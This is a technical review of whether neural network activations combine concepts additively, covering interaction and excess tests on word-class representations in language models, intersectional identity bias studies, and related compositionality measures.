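Theoretical work suggests that this is common. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure the cosine between a concept's directions in two contexts, which is 1 if the network is additive. They prove that in very wide networks, both ReLU and the smoother function erf lower this cosine. When they removed nonlinearities from the language model Gemma 4 and the vision model DINOv3, the cosine rose, and probes trained in one context worked better in another.

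Interactions between components can arise even without training. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) studied networks with random weights and inputs that represented each component separately. The hidden layers also represented combinations of components, and in ReLU networks the full combination became more dominant as layers were added.

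Training can add to the effect. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) gave ReLU networks a problem solvable with either a flat boundary or a more complex one that depended on a combination of two inputs. The networks behaved like whichever solution was faster to learn, so they sometimes used the combination unnecessarily. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) found that ReLU networks preserve more of the structure of their inputs, while networks using the smoother tanh function tend to reflect the structure of the target outputs, so the 45% figure may not apply to other nonlinearities.

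### Six language models

For the main experiment, Houghton and colleagues took sentences from six grammatically labeled collections of English text, which contain about 706,000 words in total. They chose 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. Each word appeared at least 10 times in each of its two classes, and typically between 15 and 19 times.

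Three of the models are from the OPT-BabyLM family, trained on about 100 million words of the kind available to children. The other three are from the Pythia family, trained on roughly 100 times as many tokens. The table gives final-layer results as percentages. The first three columns divide up the energy of the cell means. The last column estimates the excess by multiplying the interaction's share of that energy by the proportion of the interaction that lies outside A+B.

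| Classes and model | Word | Class | Interaction | Part of interaction inside A+B | Same, for random subspaces | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Noun/verb** | | | | | | |
| BabyLM 125M | 83.2 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 17.8 | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| BabyLM 350M | 81.0 | 6.4 | 12.6 | 16.6 | 3.9 | 10.5 |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 84.3 | 4.9 | 10.8 | 10.6 | 2.2 | 9.7 |
| Pythia 160M | 68.8 | 7.7 | 23.5 | 23.1 | 5.5 | 18.1 |
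| Pythia 410M | 65.6 | 9.5 | 24.8 | 23.9 | 3.9 | 18.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 67.0 | 8.4 | 24.6 | 20.9 | 2.1 | 19.5 |
| **Subject/object** | | | | | | |
| BabyLM 125M | 90.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 11.8 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| BabyLM 350M | 89.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 10.2 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 89.4 | 3.9 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 1.5 | 6.2 |
| Pythia 160M | 82.8 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 17.9 | 3.4 | 7.7 |
| Pythia 410M | 83.8 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
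| Pythia 1.4B | 82.8 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 1.3 | 8.1 |

The word itself accounts for most of the energy, but for nouns and verbs the interaction is larger than the class effect in every model, so the change from noun to verb differs greatly from word to word. If these changes all have about the same length, the energy shares for Pythia 1.4B imply a typical cosine of only about 0.25 between the changes for two different words. The same calculation gives about 0.45 for subjects and objects.

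The interaction accounted for less than 1% of the energy at the embedding layer, where the model has not yet used the surrounding words, and grew in later layers, as we would expect if the model works out a word's class from its context. The growth also fits the theory that nonlinear layers create interactions. The 0.56% that arose from additive input in the artificial languages is far too small to explain the results in the table, but those networks had one hidden layer, while the language models have 12 or 24. Running the same analysis on untrained copies of the models would provide a better baseline.

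These percentages describe variation across cell means. Across individual activations, the interaction explains only 2% to 8% of the variation, and the context explains more than half.

### Mostly outside the span

For nouns and verbs, between 10.6% and 23.9% of the interaction lies inside the combined span. The upper ends of the ranges for random subspaces were only 2.3% to 5.8%. So most of the interaction is excess, but more of it overlaps with the main effects than random orientation would predict. Reporting only the excess for Pythia 410M would give 18.9% and miss about a quarter of the interaction.

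The part inside the span could resemble the trapezoid described earlier, with words farther apart as nouns than as verbs, or the reverse. Houghton and colleagues conclude that abstract and word-specific information share directions. There are two reasons to be cautious about the exact split.

By the r/d rule for random directions, the chance levels for nouns and verbs imply that the span A+B had only about 40 dimensions, while the main effects of 78 words and two classes could fill 78. The researchers therefore seem to have left out weaker word directions, and any interaction along those directions would count as excess.

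Random subspaces also don't reflect how unevenly real activations vary across directions. If the activations of Pythia 1.4B varied evenly along about 200 of the model's 2,048 directions, an unrelated 43-dimensional subspace within those 200 would capture about 21% of the interaction, which matches the observed share.

The overlap between the word effect and the class direction is consistent with this explanation. It is only 0.55% in Pythia 1.4B, and Houghton and colleagues describe the two effects as nearly orthogonal. But it is still 11.3 times the chance level, compared with 9.7 times for the overlap between the interaction and the span. The two multiples are similar in the smaller Pythia models, though less so in the BabyLM models. The main effects may look more separate than the interaction and the span largely because the class effect has one direction and the combined span has about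 40. Comparing the overlaps with a null built from the models' own activations would help settle the question.

### Recovering the class from what remains

If the interaction contains information about class, a probe should still find it after the main effects are removed. Houghton and colleagues tested this in the largest model of each family. They calculated the average difference between the two classes across all words and removed that direction from every activation. They then trained a separate probe for each word, so the word's own main effect was constant and could not help the probe. As a control, they repeated the procedure with shuffled class labels.

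| Classes | Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun/verb | BabyLM 1.3B | 90% | 51% |
| Noun/verb | Pythia 1.4B | 94% | 50% |
| Subject/object | BabyLM 1.3B | 80% | 50% |
| Subject/object | Pythia 1.4B | 84% | 52% |

This is only partly independent evidence of an interaction. With two classes, a word's interaction is defined as the difference between its two averages that remains after removing the class effect, so any reliable interaction gives the probe something to detect. The probe also shows that this difference is large enough, compared with the variation between sentences, to classify most individual uses correctly.

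### Different meanings or different contexts

Some words change meaning when they change class. For example, the noun "ring" can mean a circular band, while the verb can mean to make a sound. In *Word class flexibility*, Li, Thomas and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate how similar the noun and verb meanings of 138 English words are, from 0 to 2. "Work" scored 2 and "ring" scored 0. The average noun and verb activations tended to be farther apart for words with lower ratings, especially in BERT. If the change in meaning differs from word to word, the additive model can represent it only as an interaction.

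The smaller interaction for subjects and objects fits this explanation, because a noun usually keeps its meaning when it moves from one role to the other. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared changes of meaning with changes of role in Llama-3.2-3B. In the middle layers, the median cosine distance was 0.546 between two unrelated meanings of a word, and 0.223 between uses of a word in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat." But the sentences with different meanings also used different words, which probably explains some of the gap.

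Checking whether words with low similarity ratings have larger interactions would test the role of meaning directly. If the interaction nearly disappeared for words like "work," most of it would reflect vocabulary rather than a special representation of every pairing of word and class. The structure would still be non-additive, but less surprising.

Context could also create an interaction if, for example, "walk" as a noun tends to appear in different kinds of sentences from other nouns. Houghton and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the interaction the model carries over from earlier words. Using only words outside the experiment, they trained a linear map to predict each word's activation from the activation just before it. The map's predictions explained between 8% and 21% of the final-layer interaction, and a nonlinear version changed this by at most three percentage points. In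 earlier layers of the BabyLM models, context explained as much as 44%.

This control rules out a carry-over of context that works the same way for every word, but it is weaker against other effects of context. A transformer can draw information from any earlier word, and the activation just before "walk" may not contain all of that information. A model could also combine the context with the word to select a meaning, and the control would not separate the result from the word's own representation.

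Repeated topics may also cause a problem. If several uses of "play" as a noun come from the same document about theater, what they share could survive the split-half correction.

### Rescaling, model size and language

A few dimensions of a transformer's activations are often much larger than the rest. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a handful of dimensions 10 to 100 times the median size in every model examined. Houghton and colleagues divided each dimension by its standard deviation to stop the large ones from dominating the results.

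Rescaling hardly affected the size of the interaction. For nouns and verbs in Pythia 1.4B, the interaction's share was 24.2% with rescaling and 23.8% without. The other results changed more. Without rescaling, the class effect's share rose from 8.6% to 12.4%, and the overlap between the word effect and the class direction rose from 0.55% to 2.34%.

The largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters. The interaction did not grow consistently with size within either family, but for nouns and verbs it was about twice as large in Pythia as in BabyLM. More training data could explain the difference between families, although they also differ in other ways. Scott and colleagues found that models with up to 32 billion parameters separate the meanings of ambiguous words, so differences in meaning could also produce interactions in larger models.

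All the text was in English, which turns nouns into verbs more freely than most languages do. Li and colleagues found that about 25% of words used mainly as nouns in English also occur as verbs, the highest rate among the 37 languages they studied. Patterns in English also don't always hold in other languages. English words used mainly as nouns change more in meaning between noun and verb uses than those used mainly as verbs, but most of the other languages showed no significant difference, and Croatian and Latin showed the opposite.

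## Do combined identity labels exceed their separate subspaces?

Houghton and colleagues found that representations of a word paired with a grammatical class often fall outside the combined span of the separate subspaces. Social theory gives a reason to expect something similar for combined identities, such as being both Black and a woman, but there is less evidence. Most studies measure only what a model outputs, and no published study appears to have run the full excess test on identity labels.

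### From people to activations

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the theory of intersectionality in 1989. She argued that studying race and gender separately can't fully explain the discrimination a Black woman faces, and described the combined experience as "greater than the sum of racism and sexism." In one version of the theory, according to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), identities interact to produce new or amplified effects.

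Let A be the subspace for race in a network's activations and B the subspace for gender. If being a woman amplifies the model's response to being Black, the interaction points along a race direction and stays inside A+B, as in the trapezoid example. If the model has learned a stereotype that applies only to Black women, the interaction could have a component outside A+B, and that component would be excess.

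Crenshaw's claim is about law and experience, so it doesn't strictly predict whether a network will represent a combined identity as the sum of its parts. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) call departure from such a sum a working definition of intersectionality, not the theory's own. A network could represent Black women additively without contradicting Crenshaw, and a non-additive representation need not harm anyone.

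### Early work on word embeddings

Researchers first looked for intersectional bias in word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) generally found stronger stereotyped associations when comparing the most privileged group with African American women than when comparing groups by race or gender alone. But simply adding separate race and gender biases together would also produce a larger effect than either one.

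The visualization tool *WordBias* (2021) uses a stricter rule, linking a word to "Christian males" only if the word is strongly associated with both Christians and males. This rule would miss a word associated with the combination but with neither group alone, which is the most interesting case for testing whether a combined label exceeds its separate subspaces.

Lepori (2020), in *Unequal Representations*, compared patterns of similarity between embeddings. One test used names typical of Black women, names typical of White women, and words for the concept "female." It measured how well the embeddings fit two idealized patterns, each grouping only one set of names with the concept. In GloVe, which gives each word a single fixed vector, the fit was 0.669 for White women and 0.091 for Black women. For the concept "Black," it was 0.298 for Black men and 0.174 for Black women. Sentences processed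 by BERT gave the same order, with smaller gaps. The embeddings therefore represented Black women as less feminine than White women and less Black than Black men.

This can happen without any interaction if the positions of the single labels are biased toward particular groups. Suppose White and Black people are at 1 and −1 on a race axis, and women and men are at 1 and −1 on a gender axis. The four groups form a square, so the representation is perfectly additive. If the word "woman" is at (0.5, 1), it is 0.5 away from White women and 1.5 away from Black women. If "Black" is at (−1, −0.5), it is 0.5 away from Black men and 1.5 away from Black women. Lepori similarly interprets "woman" as implicitly White and "Black" as implicitly male in the embeddings.

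### The intersection hypothesis

Cheng, Kim and Liu (2022) proposed in *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* that the bias subspace for a combination of social categories lies roughly in the intersection of the categories' individual bias subspaces. Their example of an intersectional bias is "hair weaves," which people stereotypically associate with African American women but not with African Americans or women in general.

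Under additivity, a joint label can lie anywhere in A+B, but this hypothesis restricts it to directions that race and gender share. It therefore also rules out any component outside A+B.

Cheng and colleagues estimated each category's subspace from word lists, such as "he" and "she" for gender, then found the unit vector whose squared projections onto the subspaces have the largest sum. For two subspaces, this vector lies halfway between their closest directions. If the smallest principal angle is 60°, the vector is 30° from each subspace. The method therefore returns a direction whether or not the subspaces intersect. Because this direction always lies in the subspaces' combined span, the method can't detect any part of a joint label's representation outside that span.

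The hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with Cheng and colleagues' starting view that debiasing one category at a time is inadequate. If an intersectional bias lay inside the gender subspace, deleting that subspace would remove the bias, and ordinary gender debiasing would be enough.

Cheng and colleagues' evidence is weak. They compressed the embeddings to three dimensions, drew the gender and race subspaces as planes, and observed that the planes crossed along a line, as two different planes through the origin always do in three dimensions. They also estimated an intersectional direction from names such as "Aisha" and compared it with several candidates. This direction was more similar to their intersection vector than to the gender subspace, the race subspace or random vectors, but most of the cosines were close to zero, which they attribute partly to the short word lists. At face value,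 a direction nearly perpendicular to both subspaces would better fit the view that the joint label exceeds them than the view that it lies in their intersection, though a direction estimated from a few names is also very noisy.

### Exceeding each part or exceeding the sum

Newer audits of language models have the same problem as the 2019 comparison. Many call a result intersectional if a model treats a combination worse than either identity alone. Rahul and colleagues show that simple addition can satisfy this criterion. Suppose that, compared with a Hindu man, a model rates a Hindu woman 3 points higher on anxiety and a Muslim man 4 points higher on depression. Adding these effects puts a Muslim woman 5 points away from the Hindu man, farther than either of the others, even though the identities don't interact. Adding two equally large effects satisfies the criterion whenever the angle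 between them is less than 120°.

To test the usual criterion, the researchers built 150 data sets from real model answers, each with 738 pairs of identities, and removed every interaction. The criterion wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per data set. Their own screen, which measures the distance between a group's average answers and an additive prediction, wrongly flagged an average of 0.09. When the researchers planted interactions, their screen found 84% of them, while the usual criterion found 32%, even with a null distribution corrected to preserve the main effects.

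Thirteen open models then rated 10,000 invented Indian people on 82 questionnaire items. On average, the screen flagged 3.0% of the pairs, or about 22, while the usual criterion flagged 7.1%. Only about nine pairs appeared on both lists. Gender identity and sexual orientation interacted most in every model, and changing only those two labels in otherwise identical descriptions reproduced the interaction in all 13. The same method found an interaction between caste and class in 12 models.

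The direction of these interactions was less reliable. Models attributed less anxiety to queer transgender people than the two labels predicted, but rewording the prompts weakened or removed this effect in most models.

Rahul and colleagues measure outputs, not activations. Their score is the length of a vector, so it can detect an interaction in any direction, but it doesn't show whether the interaction lies outside the span of the two identities' separate effects.

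The audit *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) varied the identities in student profiles and measured the grade level of GPT-4o-mini's explanations. The variance in grade level rose from 3.77 to 5.31 as the profiles included more identities, which the paper interprets as amplification. But the variances of independent effects add up, so the total would rise even if the identities did not interact.

*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) provides better evidence. Claude judged White speakers more malicious than Black speakers by 18.0 percentage points among men and 11.3 points among women. The 6.7-point difference between these gaps is an interaction, but it is a single number calculated from outputs. GPT-4o's judgments were close to additive.

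### Combined labels and single labels

Sainath (2026), in *Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies*, asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters which of two groups should receive the same policy benefit. The 15 groups were men and women, four racial groups, the eight combinations of gender and race, and "people in general." Sainath used the choices to estimate a utility for each group, which is higher when the model favors that group more often. Among the combinations, all three models ranked Black women highest and White men lowest.

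The study then calculated a residual for each combination:

ε = U(race and gender) − [U(race) + U(gender) − U(people in general)]

All 24 residuals, eight for each model, were positive. Adding the separately measured race and gender gaps overestimated the gap between Black women and White men by 26% to 40%.

These residuals are not interactions in the sense used earlier, because they compare prompts that name two identities with prompts that name only one. Applying the usual split to the published utilities of the eight combinations gives a different picture:

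| Model | Gender gap, race not named | Average gender gap, race named | Overestimate of largest gap | Interaction's share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 2.19 | 1.13 | 26% | 0.8% |
| Mistral | 1.07 | 0.46 | 40% | 0.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 1.15 | 0.62 | 37% | 0.4% |

The combinations are more than 99% additive in all three models. Most of the overestimate arises because the gender gap shrinks by about half when the prompt also names a race. An auditor who tests race and gender separately will still overestimate the largest gap, but this doesn't show that the models treat particular combinations specially.

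Sainath used activations only to find directions. The study averaged each group's activations over 25 neutral sentences, such as one about a woman walking to a grocery store, and fitted a direction that predicted the groups' utilities. Its cosine with the gender direction was between 0.37 and 0.50. With the race direction, the cosine was 0.03 and 0.06 in two models and 0.22 in Qwen, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. The gender direction also predicted the residuals, with correlations of about −0.95 to −0.97, largely because the shrinking gender gap gives men larger residuals than women. Any direction that separates men from women will therefore predict the residuals well.

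Utility is related to race despite the weak alignment. By the split above, race accounts for 73% to 81% of the variation in utility across the eight combinations, so a direction that predicts utility well must separate some of the racial groups. The four group averages can span up to three directions, and the study's race direction is only the strongest of them, so it may miss the racial differences that predict utility. The fitted utility direction may also differ from the directions along which the activations vary, as Garg and colleagues showed for probes. Sainath did not test the combined span, although the averages for the four races and two genders form the complete grid that such a test needs.

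### Real and simulated survey respondents

A non-additive model might be accurate if real people with several identities were also far from additive in the same measurements. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) checked this with 15 waves of Pew's large American survey panel. For each question, they represented a group by a vector of how its answers differ from the population's. They then fitted the vector for a combination, such as Black Republicans, as a weighted sum of the vectors for its two identities.

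Perfect addition would give both identities a weight of 1, and the median weights were both 0.95. The size of the combined shift was also close to the additive prediction: after correction for sampling noise, its squared length differed from the prediction by −0.0008, compared with an average of 0.0147 for pairs of identities. The researchers say that this result neither captures nor contradicts the structural and experiential account of intersectionality, because survey answers are a much narrower subject.

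Eight language models simulating the same respondents did not combine identities in this way. In 75% to 82% of cases, the error for a pair resembled the error for one identity alone more than the sum of both errors. To interpret this range, the researchers ran the same comparison on artificial cases built from GPT-4o-mini's answers. The error for one identity was the closer match 40% of the time when both identities contributed fully, and 84% when the model kept only one. The models were therefore close to keeping one identity and discarding the other. They underused race and religion most, relative to how much these identities matter to real people's answers.

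This behavior is non-additive, but it doesn't require anything specific to the combination. If a model answers for Black Republicans as it would for Republicans in general, its answer is in the span of the single-identity answers. The study reports how much weight each identity receives in the models' outputs, but not how much of an answer lies outside that span. Rennard and Xypolopoulos leave open whether the models fail to encode the identity missing from the answer or encode it and give it little weight.

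### Activations and recommendations together

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) is the closest study to an excess test, and it measured both activations and outputs. Yan, Wu and Le gave five models conversations that hinted at a user's race, gender or age, for example by mentioning Kwanzaa, and then asked for five movie recommendations. Some conversations contained cues for two identities. Matched versions replaced one or both sets of cues with neutral phrases, giving four versions in a two-by-two grid.

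Let v_A and v_B be the changes in activation caused by each set of cues alone, and v_AB the change caused by both. In an additive network, v_AB equals v_A + v_B. The researchers fitted

v_AB ≈ αv_A + βv_B

separately for each conversation and layer. This is a small combined-span test, because the weights can take any value and only the part of v_AB outside the span of v_A and v_B remains unexplained. For race and gender in Llama-3-8B, the average weights were 0.84 and 0.80, so the two cues did not simply add even within the span.

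Across the five models, an average of 30% to 42% of the length of v_AB remained unexplained, or about 9% to 18% of its squared length. The unexplained part would be only a few percent of the centred energy of all four cells, the measure used in earlier sections, because the interaction in each cell is a quarter of v_AB − v_A − v_B.

It is also unclear how much of the leftover has to do with identity, because the study has no baseline from unrelated cues. Cues about two unrelated hobbies might leave just as much unexplained. When the researchers replaced v_A and v_B with vectors from another conversation about the same identities, the average fit fell from 0.646 to 0.095. Most of what the vectors capture is therefore specific to the wording or topic of one conversation, and the same may be true of the leftover. Averaging each cell over many conversations before fitting would better test the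 identities themselves.

The study tested outputs separately from activations. One test measured whether the effect of changing one identity depended on the other. In Llama-3-8B, for example, replacing White cues with Black cues raised the share of race-stereotyped movies by 26 percentage points when the other cues suggested a woman, but only 10 points when they suggested a man. After correction for multiple tests, 12 of 405 such interactions were significant. The table compares these interactions with the activation results.

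| Model | Length of v_AB left unexplained | Significant output interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 30–31% | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 32–34% | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 33–34% | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36–39% | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 6 |

The two columns show no clear relationship. Llama has the smallest leftover but five interactions, while Qwen3-8B has a larger leftover and no interactions. Five models are too few to be sure, but output interactions seem to be a poor predictor of the leftover's size.

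The researchers also measured how much the plots of the recommended movies changed. Two sets of cues together shifted the plots 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate shifts. Some of this shortfall may come from the measure. A distance can't be negative, so even changes unrelated to identity increase each separate shift, and the sum counts them twice. A list of five movies also has limited room for two kinds of stereotype. In a similar comparison that counted stereotyped movies instead, the researchers found no significant departures from addition in 90 tests for one identity and three in 90 for the other.

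Yan and colleagues say the non-additive behavior could come from the unexplained part of the activations, from how later steps turn activations into outputs, or from both.

### Non-additive behavior from additive activations

Later steps could be entirely responsible, as in this simple example. Suppose each of two identities adds 2 to the log-odds that a model gives a certain answer. The activations are (0, 0) for neither identity, (2, 0) and (0, 2) for one, and (2, 2) for both, so they have no interaction or excess. The model adds the two numbers and a constant to get the log-odds. The constant determines how common the answer is without either identity.

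| | Probability with a constant of −3 | Probability with a constant of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither identity | 5% | 27% |
| One identity | 27% | 73% |
| Both identities | 73% | 95% |
| Additive prediction for both | 49% | 119% |

The combination appears to amplify the bias with the first constant and weaken it with the second, although the activations are the same in both cases. With the second constant, the additive prediction also falls outside the range from 0 to 1, so it can't be a probability. An interaction measured in percentage points, such as Claude's 6.7 points, could arise this way if the groups had different starting probabilities.

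Rounding can have a similar effect. When Rahul and colleagues rounded additive data to the few answers allowed on a questionnaire, about 3 of the 738 pairs departed noticeably from addition. Their screen then flagged at least one pair in 20% of the data sets.

A model can also represent information that its outputs don't show. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested models on mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names. The decisions showed no bias, yet the models retained and amplified demographic information across their layers. The study examined race alone, but a network could also represent a combination of identity labels in directions that don't affect a particular answer.

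Logits, the next-token scores a language model computes before converting them to probabilities, are a more direct output measure because they depend linearly on the final normalized activation. If the final normalized activations are additive on average, the average logits are too, so an interaction in the logits is evidence of an interaction in those activations. Researchers still need the activations themselves to determine whether the interaction lies inside or outside the combined span.

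## How does the test compare with other tests of compositional representation?

A representation is compositional if one rule builds every combination from its parts. Addition is the simplest such rule, and finding excess outside the per-concept subspaces can rule out only addition. Other tests measure additivity differently, check whether a decoder trained on some combinations works on new ones, or allow more complex rules. The tests often give different results on the same activations.

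The disagreements are easy to calculate in two examples from earlier sections. Both have main effects of ±(2, 0, 0) and ±(0, 1, 0) and an interaction that accounts for 4.8% of the energy. The interaction is all excess in the raised example but lies inside the combined span in the trapezoid.

| | (+,+) | (+,−) | (−,+) | (−,−) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised example | (2, 1, 0.5) | (2, −1, −0.5) | (−2, 1, −0.5) | (−2, −1, 0.5) |
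| Trapezoid | (2.5, 1, 0) | (1.5, −1, 0) | (−2.5, 1, 0) | (−1.5, −1, 0) |

### The interaction's share of variance

The most direct alternative is the interaction's energy fraction, which can refute additivity regardless of the interaction's direction. It therefore gives the raised example and the trapezoid the same score, although only one of them has any excess.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* reports this share for small transformers that have to infer a hidden task from a sequence. In one experiment, the task is a biased die and the sequence is a series of rolls. In another, it is a Markov chain, in which the current symbol sets the probabilities of the next one. The researchers crossed three tasks with six possible current symbols and measured the interaction at the end of the sequence:

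| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Markov chains | <0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 42.0% | 51.2% |

The difference makes sense because a die has no memory, so the best prediction depends only on which die it is. In the Markov chains, every pairing of task and symbol has its own randomly drawn probabilities, so the last layers have to represent something specific to each pairing. If the 18 cell means were unrelated vectors, with no additive structure, we would expect an interaction share of about 10/17, or 59%. The last layer's share is 51%, which is not far below that. Noise can't explain a share this large, because variation within cells makes up only 0.5% of that layer's variance.

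The share is informative only if the labels explain most of the variance in the activations. In another experiment, the hidden task was a string of brackets scattered among random symbols. At some positions, the task and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variance, so an analysis of cell means would have missed nearly all of the variation in the activations.

A small share can still reflect meaningful structure. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, trained 45 transformers of 4,051 parameters each on data about groups of three binary variables, in which one variable (the parent) influences the other two (the children). Each combination of variable and value has its own token, so each group's token embeddings form a three-by-two grid. The interaction in this grid was small, but almost all of it distinguished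 the parent from the children.

Each of the embeddings' main directions of variation closely matched one main effect or one interaction, which suggests that the interaction is nearly at right angles to the main effects. If so, measuring an angle or counting dimensions would show clear excess, but measuring the share of variance would show very little.

Mohammadpour and Franke also examined pairs of tokens, just after the attention step that combines them. They fitted the activation for each pair as a sum of one vector per token. There are 24 pairs and 11 fitted vectors, so even random activations would leave only 13/23, or 57%, of the variance unexplained. The trained networks left orders of magnitude less unexplained.

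### Rebuilding combinations from their parts

*Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) proposed a more general score called tree reconstruction error. The researcher chooses a distance measure and a rule for combining vectors, then searches for the part vectors that best reproduce the network's representations when combined. The score is the average distance between the reproduced and actual representations. Researchers can use it to reject the hypothesis that the chosen rule, with one vector per part, generates the representations.

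If the rule is addition and the distance is squared length, the parts that best fit a balanced grid of cell means are the grand mean and the main effects. The error is then the average energy of the interaction, so the two tests are the same.

Rules other than addition can give a different answer. Andreas points out that an unrestricted rule always achieves an error of zero, because it can list the correct output for every combination. Even a modest extension of addition can give zero error when there is excess. Suppose the rule adds the parts' vectors in the first two coordinates but multiplies them in the third. In the raised example, the parts (±2, 0, ±1) and (0, ±1, ±0.5) then reproduce every cell mean exactly, so the reconstruction error is zero although 4.8% of the energy lies outside the combined span.

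The choice of parts also matters. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) applied the method to phrases in language models, but used the models' own representations of the shorter phrases as the parts. In *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023), Trager, Perera and colleagues compared both approaches in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They embedded captions for every attribute-object pair, then averaged over objects to get a vector for each attribute, and over attributes to get one for each object. They call these averages "ideal words."

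CLIP then labeled images by choosing the best attribute and object. The table shows how often it chose both correctly with each of three kinds of caption vector.

| Caption vectors | MIT-States (everyday objects) | UT Zappos (shoes) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate vector for every pair | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| Sum of vectors for the separate words | 10.0% | 8.4% |
| Sum of ideal words | 11.5% | 10.8% |

Ideal words beat the separate words on both data sets. On MIT-States, they also beat the original captions, while replacing 28,175 vectors with 360.

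This accuracy doesn't show that the captions were additive. Trager and colleagues prove that the additive approximation gives the same prediction for an image whenever the model's best choice of attribute doesn't depend on the object and its best choice of object doesn't depend on the attribute, which can be true even when the interaction is large. They also prove that the embeddings are exactly additive only if the model treats the concepts as independent given the image. "Green house" is a natural exception, because "house" changes what "green" means. When the researchers gave an image generator the sum of the ideal words instead, "green" meant the color.

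Additive reconstruction can also show how training changes a network. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers on some combinations of two concepts, such as color and shape. They then approximated the classifiers' activations as sums of concept vectors and measured the share of variation this explained (R²). R² exceeded 0.8 only when training covered more than about 75% of the combinations. Because the measure uses individual images, variation in position or background also lowers R², so even a perfectly additive network could score well below 1.

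Vectors that identify individual concepts well don't necessarily combine well. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, extracted concept vectors from CLIP's embeddings of simple colored shapes. Vectors from one standard method scored an average of 0.907 out of 1 at distinguishing images with a concept from images without it, but their average precision in predicting combinations such as "red sphere" was only 0.780. Vectors made by averaging over labeled images did almost perfectly.

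### Transfer to new combinations

Neuroscientists often ask the more practical question of whether a decoder that learns a concept in one setting still works in another. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) measured this with cross-condition generalization performance in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* gives a simple example, in which a linear decoder is trained to distinguish triangles from circles using only red shapes, then tested on blue ones. Ordinary held-out testing would include both colors in training.

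We reject the hypothesis that one decision boundary for shape works in both colors if the score is low. The parallelism score, a companion measure that Yang and colleagues also used, is the cosine between a concept's directions in two contexts. It is 1 in an additive network.

The two examples show how far transfer and excess can come apart. For each concept, place the boundary halfway between the two training cells and at right angles to the line joining them:

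| | Transfer, first concept | Transfer, second concept | Parallelism, first concept | Parallelism, second concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised example | 100% | 100% | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Trapezoid | 100% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Both concepts transfer perfectly in the raised example, even though it has excess. In the trapezoid, which has no excess, the second concept transfers no better than guessing. Its boundary tilts toward the first concept's direction, so changing the first concept moves a test point to the wrong side.

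In the raised example, transfer of the second concept fails only when the interaction becomes longer than that concept's main effect. At that point, the interaction accounts for 16.7% of the energy. If it grows further, every prediction the decoder makes is wrong.

Real neurons can produce below-chance scores too. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* used recordings from people doing a task with on-screen prey. A decoder trained to tell whether a person's own position was on the left or right scored 0.73 on the position of the prey they chose to pursue and 0.32 on the position of the prey they did not choose. Chance was 0.5, and both results were statistically significant. The score of 0.32 means that the code for left and right was partly reversed for the prey they did not choose.

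Principal angles can't detect a reversal, because a direction and its opposite span the same line. The paper notes that its subspace analysis could not establish whether a decoder would transfer. A full grid of cell means would reveal the reversal, because opposite effects cancel in the average and appear as an interaction.

Transfer and extra dimensions can also occur together. Bernardi and colleagues found that neurons in the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus represented several variables in a form that generalized, and that a linear classifier could still decode many other groupings of the conditions. The raised example is similar, with a third number that shows whether the two signs match.

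Learning can produce a code that transfers between sets of stimuli. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, neurons' preferences for one context over another were not significantly correlated across two stimulus sets at the start of training (r = −0.15). By the end of training, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one set worked on the other.

For artificial networks, Uselis and colleagues varied how many combinations appeared in training. With three values per concept and two training combinations for each value, their classifiers were almost perfect on combinations they had seen. On unseen combinations, accuracy fell by about 78% for colored handwritten digits. A large gap between seen and unseen combinations remained even with up to four times as many images of the same training combinations.

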